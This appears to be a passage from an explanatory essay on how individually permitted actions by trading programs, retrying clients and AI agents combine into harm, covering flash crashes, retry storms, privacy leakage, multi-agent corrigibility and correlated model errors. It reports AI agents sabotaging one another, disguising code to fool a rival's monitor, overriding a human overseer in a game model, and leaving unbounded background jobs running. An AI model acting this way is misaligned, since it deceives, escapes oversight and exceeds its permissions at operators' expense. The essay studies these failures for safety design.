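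During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. The price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fall ended with the pause, though one episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause was shorter than the time a person would need to read an alert and decide what to do.

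The fall had already spread to the stock market, because some traders had bought E-minis cheaply while selling the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal, and exchanges later cancelled many of the trades.

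*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the fastest traders had behaved differently that day. The researchers had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the slower ones as market makers. They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before for the high-frequency traders, but it changed for the market makers.

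The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Someone watching the fastest programs for a change in behaviour would have found none, because they traded on Thursday as they had from Monday to Wednesday, even though the market had far more to sell.

Traders who behave as usual can still make a fall worse. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. These traders were much more likely than market makers to take the last contracts available at a given price, just before the price moved. On a calm day this makes the price move a few milliseconds sooner, but on 6 May it removed some of the last remaining buy orders. Shortly before the pause, they also sold about 2,000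 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they sold. Since prices and holdings affect each other, the statistics alone can't show how much these traders contributed to the fall.

The fund's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders designed to execute immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues note that another study of the program's trades found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do execute immediately.

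At least one participant broke the rules. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Sarao had placed large spoof sell orders on the day of the crash, and the authorities claimed that these contributed to it. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later studied the market data and judged it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. In 2010 the regulators' staffs had explained the crash without mentioning him. It is still an imperfect example of harm from permitted actions, because nobody can know what would have happened without Sarao's orders.

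### Overloads that outlast their cause

Computer outages can happen without any participant breaking a rule. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after the event that started them has ended. A common form is the retry storm. When a server doesn't answer in time, the program that sent the request tries again, which is sensible if the fault is brief. If thousands of programs do this at once, the repeated requests can keep the server too busy to answer any of them in time.

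Suppose a server can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Each program that sends a request waits two seconds for an answer and makes at most three attempts. The server handles requests in order of arrival, including those that have already timed out. Then the server goes down for ten seconds.

| Time since the outage began | New requests per second | Repeated requests per second | Total per second |
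|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 4 to 10 seconds | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| After the server returns | 80 | 160 | 240 |

When the server comes back, 1,920 requests are waiting. Working through them at full speed takes over 19 seconds, but each sender gives up and tries again after two seconds, so every answer arrives too late. The load therefore stays at 240 requests a second after the outage ends, and the backlog grows by 140 a second until the queue is full. Without retries, 800 requests would have been waiting, and the server would have cleared them in 40 seconds.

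The example depends on the server wasting work on requests whose senders have given up. If it skipped those requests, it could complete 100 useful requests a second, more than the 80 it needs to, and the retries would die away. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) similarly describes the classic single-server case as one in which the queue stays full and useful work stays near zero long after the original disturbance.

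The length of the outage also matters. After a one-second outage, 80 requests would be waiting, and the server would clear them in four seconds, before any sender retried. After the ten-second outage, the server would not recover on its own. Each new request arrives three times and the server can process only 100 a second, so engineers would have to cut new requests from the 80 a second it handled before the outage to below about 33.

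*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system vulnerable when it works at its current load but might not recover from a disturbance. In the example, the server is vulnerable between about 33 and 100 new requests a second. Operators choose to run systems in this state because avoiding it is expensive. Staying below 33 requests a second would leave two thirds of the server's capacity unused. The paper also describes a system that handles 3,000 requests a second with a database that can answer only 300. This works because a cache, a store of ready-made answers, deals with 90% of the requests. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

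Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and added one failure from inside Twitter. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to other companies, were metastable failures. One in December 2021 disrupted airlines and payment systems for several hours.

Retries sustained more than half of the failures the team studied. Engineers' mistakes or hidden software bugs triggered about 45% of them, and surges in load triggered about 35%. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by reducing load directly, for example by refusing requests. Some incident reports were vague, so the researchers had to judge whether a failure was metastable. Companies also tend to publish reports on their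 worst outages, so the sample is more useful for showing how these failures work than for estimating how often they happen.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that ordinary safeguards deal with the vast majority of failures in cloud systems, and that metastable failures are a rare exception. A retry rule is one of those safeguards, and engineers keep using it because it helps in nearly every brief fault.

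Marc Brooker, a cloud engineer, accepted the diagnosis of Bronson and colleagues and its main practical consequence, which is to treat the self-sustaining loop, rather than the event that triggered it, as the cause of the outage. But Brooker (2021) thought the paper overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. If he is right, the pattern doesn't depend on anything specific to web servers, so it is more likely to appear among agents too.

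### Language models in the same loops

The trading programs of 2010 and the retrying programs in these outages followed fixed rules and were not language models, so their behaviour is evidence about AI agents only by analogy. The analogy depends on agents sharing something, each agent's action changing it, and that change leading other agents to act in the same direction. Agents that read web pages and reason about them can meet all three conditions, as the hotel agents did.

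An agent can write a program that acts much faster than the model can, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. The comparison can therefore still apply, even though a language model usually takes seconds to choose its next step and a high-frequency trader acts in milliseconds. The experiment is direct evidence that language-model agents can flood a shared system, but not that the overload can continue after its cause has gone.

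Agents might also multiply retries. Suppose an agent's web tool tries a page three times before it reports a failure, and the model calls the tool up to three times. One task could then produce nine requests, a total that neither the tool's designer nor the model's developer would have chosen. At 80 tasks a second, the failing server would receive up to 720 requests a second, instead of the 240 it would receive if only the tool retried.

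Judgement could also make agents less likely to overload a site. The fund's program in 2010 sold regardless of price, whereas a language model can read an error message, recognise that a site is overloaded and come back an hour later. Agents that wait for different lengths of time would also spread out their requests. But an agent told to finish today may try to get the same information another way, such as through the site's search page, and add load there. Which response is more common probably depends on the model and its instructions, and tests with fixed retry rules can't measure it.

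Work on agents in markets and power networks is at a similarly early stage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. In one of its scenarios, the agents follow one another into the same trades and make prices swing. The researchers based the scenario on existing literature and recent technical developments, to identify risks in advance. Engineers can test for this pattern, but the scenario includes no estimate of how many agents it would take to produce the swings, or how quickly they would have to react.

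## Combination: permitted steps that add up to harm

Two different permitted actions can together cause harm if one supplies what the other lacks, whereas overload takes thousands of repeated actions. A permission check that evaluates each request separately will approve both actions.

Suppose a company lets a reporting agent publish the average pay of any team with at least ten members, but nobody's individual salary. In March the agent reports that a team of ten earns 50,000 on average. One person joins, nobody else's pay changes, and in April the agent reports that the team of eleven averages 51,000. Anyone who has seen both reports can work out what the newcomer earns:

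(11 × 51,000) − (10 × 50,000) = 561,000 − 500,000 = 61,000

Both reports followed the company's rule, and neither reveals the salary on its own. A larger minimum team size would not help, because the same subtraction works when a team grows from 100 to 101. Rounding offers some protection. If the agent had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, the newcomer's pay could have been anything from 50,500 to 71,500. But a reader who can also ask about other groups that include the newcomer can narrow that range.

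### How answers add up

In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how inaccurate a database's answers must be to protect people from someone who can ask many questions. They considered a database with one yes-or-no entry per person, such as whether each of 1,000 employees has taken sick leave. An analyst can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a "yes". The database adds an error of at most E to each answer.

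If the analyst has answers for every possible group, they can look for a list of 1,000 entries that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. The list the analyst finds may wrongly mark some people "no" when their true entry is "yes". For this group, the true count is the group's full size, and the count from the analyst's list is zero. Both counts are within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to people wrongly marked "yes", so the analyst's list has at most 4E mistakes. If E is 10, the analyst is right about at least 960 of the 1,000 employees.

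Nobody could ask about every possible group, since 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that an analyst can recover nearly all the entries by asking about a manageable number of randomly chosen groups, if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 here. To protect the entries, a database that gets many such questions therefore has to give rather inaccurate answers or stop answering.

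Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns this into a rule for designers. The database adds random noise to each answer, and a number called ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the result. For any possible output, and any two databases that differ only in one person's data:

probability with one version of the data ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

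When ε is small, an observer learns little about any individual from one answer. If the database gives k answers, each with fresh noise, the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities, so one person's data can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The privacy loss from k answers is therefore at most k times the loss from one. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of a single answer by a factor of at most 1.11. Over 50 answers, the factor could reach e⁵, or about 148.

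The rule gives a worst case, and later results give tighter limits for long series of questions. A designer can use it to choose a total, keep a running count and refuse further questions once the total is used up. The count has to include everyone who might compare answers, because two agents with separate allowances could together learn more than the designer intended. Few other kinds of harm have a rule like this, and nobody has a formula, for example, for how much each forwarded email adds to the risk of a leak.

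### When each feature works as specified

Telephone engineers met a related problem, which they called feature interaction, when exchanges became programmable and companies began to sell features such as call barring and call forwarding. Suppose a father bars calls from the family's phone to a certain number, and his daughter's friend has set her own phone to forward calls to that number. When the daughter rings her friend, the exchange connects her to the barred number. The barring feature checks her friend's number, which isn't barred, and correctly allows the call. The forwarding feature then sends it on, as the friend asked.

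Whether anything went wrong depends on why the father wanted the bar. If he was worried about the cost of calling that number, the bar may have worked, since the customer who forwards a call usually pays for the forwarded part. If he wanted to stop his daughter from talking to whoever answers there, it failed completely. The specification, to block calls to a number, fits both purposes, and the difference between them didn't matter until somebody else used forwarding.

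Some features conflict more directly. A customer might have call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives, and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. A second call triggers both features, but the exchange can't apply both to the same call.

An exchange could fix the first case by passing the caller's list of barred numbers along with the call and checking it again before the final connection. But forwarding would then depend on barring, and so would every later feature that can redirect a call, such as conference calling. The fix also requires one company to control the exchange, or several companies to agree to pass on the list.

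Two office agents could together leak a confidential contract while each does what its operator asked. The first agent handles contracts and may email them to colleagues, but not to anyone outside the company. The second belongs to a colleague on holiday, who has told it to forward her mail to a freelancer covering her work. When the first agent emails her the contract, the second forwards it to the freelancer, though the company meant to keep it internal.

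### What theory says about leaks

With only two agents, an administrator could find that route by reading their instructions. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether a program could find such routes in any access-control system. They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has to that resource, such as reading or writing a file. Commands change the table if it already contains the rights they require. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it, and others might create new users or files.

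The safety question is whether any sequence of permitted commands can put a particular right into a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof uses the table to imitate a computer. The cells hold the computer's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and the right enters a new cell exactly when the computer's program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. A procedure that answered the safety question for every system could decide this too, so it can't exist.

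The question can be answered in some restricted systems, such as those in which each command makes only one elementary change to the table. It can also be answered in systems that never create new users or resources, because the number of possible tables is finite. But even ten agents, ten files and a single right give 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Researchers later designed more restrictive systems in which a program can find the answer quickly.

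Agents that create files and start other agents don't fit the restriction to a fixed set of users and resources. A particular group of agents may still be safe, and a designer might be able to prove that it never leaks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper, draws the same distinction for alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend). It cites proofs that nobody can verify alignment in general, but acknowledges that these results cover the worst case and some restricted systems are easy to check.

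A guarantee can also hold for each part of a system but fail when the parts are combined. Suppose a secret PIN contains the digit 7. One program picks a random digit, say 5, and publishes it. Another adds the random digit to the secret one, drops any tens and publishes the result, which is 2. Each published digit was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 whatever the secret was, so neither alone reveals anything about it. Someone who has both can add the dropped ten back to the 2 and subtract 5 to recover the 7. Daryl McCullough showed in 1988 that a more realistic security property, which limits what users can learn about other people's secret activity, can hold for each of two systems but fail once they are connected.

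Other properties still hold when agents are combined. If no agent in a company ever emails an outsider, the group never does either. Rules that restrict each individual action carry over from members to the group, but guarantees about what somebody can learn, or about a total, may not. Anderson claims more broadly that groups of AI agents can lack safety properties their members have and gain dangerous capabilities that no member has. He also cites research in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone.

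### How quickly combinations multiply

An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs of different tools. If order matters and the agent can use a tool more than once, it has 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible five-step sequences. Testing them all at one per second would take almost ten years. A 51st tool would add 50 pairs and 32.5 million sequences.

These counts leave out the content of each step. "Send an email" is one tool, but its effect depends on the recipient, the attachment and everything the agent has read so far. The counts also treat all sequences as equally relevant, although an agent with a purpose will never try most of them. They measure how many cases a designer would face without a way to group them, but not how many of those cases are harmful.

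### Loops and background jobs in a live laboratory

Evidence about real agents is more limited than the theory. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

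The most relevant failure occurred during ordinary use, without an attacker. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The instruction didn't define when an email had been dealt with. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, then limited it to unread messages. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs attention. An agent that answered the same five emails each time would send 240 messages a day. Each message might be polite and accurate, and a monitor without a record of the earlier replies would have no reason to stop the next one.

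The study's test of endless loops is harder to classify. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, with no condition for stopping either, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted that they would waste resources, but it left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

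In another attempt, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol nobody had requested, then ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Shapira and colleagues treat this as an attack because an outsider was using up the owner's computing resources. But the requests contained no deception, and an owner could have made them innocently. The researchers describe the requests that led to endless background programs as routine.

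The researchers designed these tests after a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, took it for an infinite loop and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Another test caused more obvious damage. A researcher asked two agents to remember their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Each email would have been harmless on its own, but she sent them to see whether she could exhaust the server. Most of the study's other failures are less relevant here because outsiders impersonated an owner, pressured an agent into handing over private emails, or planted instructions in a document it trusted.

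The researchers aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They gave the agents unrestricted access to the command line and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent. A more careful setup would probably have prevented some of the failures. The repeated replies depended less on those choices, because they required only a mailbox and an instruction that many owners might write.

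### Agents that defer alone but not together

In each of these cases, somebody could at least stop the agents. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, but this property can also fail to carry over from single agents to groups. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this mathematically by extending an earlier model of one agent and one human overseer.

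In the earlier model, the agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. It doesn't know whether its action would be good or bad for the human, who does. Waiting is valuable because the human can block a bad action. But the human sometimes chooses wrongly, so an agent that is confident enough does better by acting at once. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits when:

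−σ²/(2β) ≤ μ ≤ σ²/(2β)

When σ and β both equal 1, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It switches itself off if it expects a lower value and acts without asking if it expects a higher one.

Agrawal and colleagues' main example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either agent. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table shows each agent's estimate of the value of each combination of choices, with agent 1's estimate first.

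| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (expected value 0.49) to acting (0.48), and the same holds for agent 2 when agent 1 is off. Each is therefore correctable on its own. If both are present and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking. Agent 2 then does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Both agents overriding the manager is the only outcome in which neither can gain by changing its choice alone, even though, by their own estimates, both would have been better off if both had waited.

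Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money, and defects because waiting would let the manager run only that campaign. Neither wants to escape oversight for its own sake. Both want whatever is best for the firm, and they differ only in what they believe.

The result depends on how the actions combine. If the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values, correctable agents would stay correctable in a group of any size. The other campaign would add the same amount whether an agent acted or waited, so it wouldn't affect the agent's choice. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because slight departures from simple addition can break the guarantee. In one example, running both campaigns brings an additional benefit of 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 then reaches 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it acts. An agent that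 starts at 0.2 reaches only 0.35 and still waits. A small departure therefore means the guarantee no longer covers every group, but it changes the behaviour only of agents near the threshold.

An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. In the version by Agrawal and colleagues, each system receives a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. If a system believes the other will wait with probability p, its expected payoff is 6p + 2(1 − p) from waiting and 4p + 3(1 − p) from acting, so waiting is better when p is greater than 1/3. Both waiting and both acting are stable, since neither system gains by switching alone, so the result depends on what each system expects the other to do.

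The model describes ideal decision-makers who choose at the same moment and can't communicate. The researchers didn't test language models, which may not weigh options this way. The model also assumes that each agent can act without approval. A firm could remove that option by building its software so that no campaign can start without the manager's approval. The result matters most where operators let agents act alone and rely on them to judge when to ask.

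### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic tested language models in a conflict of this kind, based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the server software of one application, each in a different programming language. The agents shared the machine that ran the application and at first did not know about one another. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

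Each instruction was reasonable, but the agents could not carry out all three, because one agent's success would undo another's work. Copies of every model soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down rival processes. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust server identify itself as the TypeScript version so a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

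In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended with one agent locking the others out or was never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often removed their malicious code, apologised to the others and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before reversing course, so greater ability didn't bring restraint from the start.

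The experiment supports the argument only in part. Instructions that were each legitimate caused a conflict, and somebody reading any one of them would not have predicted it. But an agent that hides its code behind a false name is being deceptive, so it no longer counts as well-behaved. Locking a colleague's account is also harmful as a single action, and a per-action monitor could catch it. The situation before the sabotage is better evidence. Three agents with ordinary permissions were each trying to replace the same software, and they could not all have succeeded even if they had behaved perfectly.

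A person who saw all three instructions could have resolved the conflict in a minute by choosing a language. The Mythos 5 results suggest that better models can settle such disputes themselves, but the tasks were still incompatible after the truces, so at least two of the three users would not get what they asked for.

### Whether good design can restrict combinations

Most combinations of permitted actions are harmless, and designers can group tools by what they do instead of examining every combination. Suppose ten of an agent's 50 tools read private data and five send messages outside the company. Only 50 pairs combine a tool from each group, and the designer can forbid the agent from sending anything outside once it has read private data. That rule blocks every five-step sequence in which a private read comes before an outside message, which is about 46 million of the 312.5 million possible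 sequences, and the designer doesn't need to test any of them.

This rule handles the growing number of combinations well, but it would also stop a customer-service agent from reading an order and emailing the customer about it. An exception for customers would allow this, but it would need a way to tell which data belongs to which customer. The rule also fails if one agent reads private data and passes it to a second agent that has read none itself, unless the first agent passes along a record of where the data came from.

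Some newer defences keep such a record. *AGATE* (2026) concerns attackers who spread a harmful effect over several legitimate operations. It proposes tracking the source of information and the authority behind it from one step to the next. Software that checks an agent's tool calls is well suited to this, but *AGATE* acknowledges that such software can miss the effects of programs started by a tool or of services elsewhere.

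Restrictions work best when one designer can set rules for all the parts. A telephone company can make its exchange check forwarded calls against the caller's call-barring rules, and a firm can give one person the final say over which language its software uses. The pay example is harder because the two reports might come from different departments' agents, each with its own correct rule about minimum team size. Großmann raises a related problem with proposals to align whole groups of agents, which is that even a well-designed group has to deal with people and institutions outside it. If the freelancer covering for a colleague also has an agent that forwards mail, the company's rules don't cover where the contract goes next, and its records don't show it.

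## Similarity: many agents making the same choice

Harm can also arise because thousands of agents do the same thing at once, unlike the leak of the confidential contract, which happened because two agents did different things. The number of agents that act on an average day may look safe even though many times more act on the worst day.

Suppose a small bank has 10,000 customers, each with an agent that manages their savings. Each agent is allowed to move its customer's money to another bank if it finds a better account, and does so on 1% of days. The bank can expect an average of 100 transfers a day and keeps enough cash for 300. Whether that is enough cash depends on how similar the agents are.

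### The mathematics of a bad day

If the agents decide independently, chance differences mostly cancel. On a given day, some agents move money they would usually have left in place, but about as many do the reverse, so the total stays near 100. If they all react to the same news, their changes don't cancel, and the total can end up far from 100.

The standard deviation measures how far a total typically strays from its mean, and it is the square root of the variance. For N agents that each act with probability p, where r is the correlation between any two of them:

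mean = N p

variance = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

When r is 0, one agent's choice gives no information about another's, and when r is 1, all agents make the same choice. Each agent adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each ordered pair of agents adds r times that amount. Because 10,000 agents form almost 100 million ordered pairs, even a weak correlation adds more to the variance than the agents do individually.

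| Correlation r | Mean transfers per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

With no correlation, the bank would see between about 80 and 120 transfers on 95% of days, and practically never 300. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the mean. Since the number of transfers can't fall below zero, a spread that wide requires many days with few transfers and occasional days with far more than the mean. For example, suppose no agent moves any money on ten days out of eleven. On the eleventh, a rival bank raises its interest rate, and 1,100 agents (11%) transfer their customers' savings. The mean is still 100 a day, but the bank runs out of cash. Anyone who checked a single transfer would only see an agent moving savings to a better account, as its customer had asked.

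Even with a correlation of only 0.1, if one agent moves its customer's money, the chance that another does so on the same day rises from 1% to about 11%. On the bad day, 89% of the agents still leave the money where it is.

Dividing N by the bracket in the formula gives an effective number of independent agents:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

The bank's effective number of customers is about ten, so its daily total varies as much, relative to its size, as it would with ten independent customers. More customers would barely reduce this variation, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

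### Where the similarity comes from

Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model. Agents share a model when their operators buy from the same company, and they share instructions when operators copy a template or keep the default. They share tools and data when they consult the same comparison site, and they start together when operators schedule them for the same hour. The savings agents could run on ten different models and still make the same choice at the same time if they all read one site at eight in the morning.

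In an early version of its fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents with the same model at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate working copy of the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half made either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

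These coincidences are mostly harmless, but a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how similarity can harm the agents themselves. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents, which could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic acknowledges that agents in real use should vary more. In one test, it gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to search 15 software projects for security flaws, yet the agents came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The forum doesn't fully explain this, because the agents that built compilers could also communicate. Anthropic still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

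### How alike different models are

Agents may make the same mistakes even when their operators use different companies' models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a set of job applications. In one set of answers, from 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. In the other, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

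Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If the trend with accuracy continues, buying from several companies will provide less variety as models improve.

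In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the effective number directly. They had copies of small open models choose between a right and a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The correlation in errors between copies of one model ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, depending on the model, and averaged 0.40 between different models. By the formula, ten copies of a model with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2.

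They then had copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where prices combine the traders' judgements. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time. Increasing the number of agents from five to 40 did not measurably improve accuracy.

Much of the similarity seems to come from preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues compared a small and a larger version of one model before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so skipping the step to get more variety would leave a developer with a less accurate model. Giving the agents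 different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The models in this study had at most 70 billion parameters, and a test of misconceptions may exaggerate how often models err together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If some questions are hard for every model, two unrelated models will fail on the same ones.

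Whether the agents agree matters more to the bank than why. If all 10,000 agents misread the same confusing notice, they move together whether they share a flaw or the notice would have misled anybody. The reason affects the remedy, since a mixture of models won't help with a notice that confuses all of them. Correlations on test questions can't simply go into the bank's formula, because nobody has measured r for savings agents. But a correlation far below 0.40 would still put the bank in trouble, since the standard deviation already equals the mean at 0.01.

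### When a better algorithm gives worse results

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The usual worry is a shock that affects all of them at once, as a disease can kill every plant in a field. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

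In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate on the same list, which may be wrong. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it gets an independent judgment and may find a good candidate the algorithm ranked too low.

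For example, suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the firms' own rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. The algorithm is slightly more accurate. Each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.46, so the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

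| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm hires better people on average if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, the average quality of each firm's hires is 1.236, compared with 1.241 if neither did. The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and a considerably more accurate algorithm would turn it into a gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which both firms do best to choose the algorithm and both end up worse off. They don't show that real algorithms have that level of accuracy.

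*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But the total can hide what happens to individuals. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. This gap overstates the effect of shared errors, because some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable and random ranking ignores suitability. Applicants may also gain on average. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which monoculture helped applicants find suitable jobs but made the results more uneven for those at high risk.

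### High prices without an agreement

Prices are a harder case, because agents that make similar choices can benefit their operators at buyers' expense. Suppose two shops each buy the same kettle for 10 and share 100 buyers a day. If both charge 16, each sells 50 and earns 300. A shop that cuts its price to 15 attracts all 100 buyers and earns 500 for a day. But if the other shop responds and both end up charging 11, each earns 50 a day. The first shop has then gained 200 once and loses 250 every day after, so a shop that expects a response keeps its price at 16. Buyers together pay 500 a day more than they would at 11, although the shops never communicated or made an agreement.

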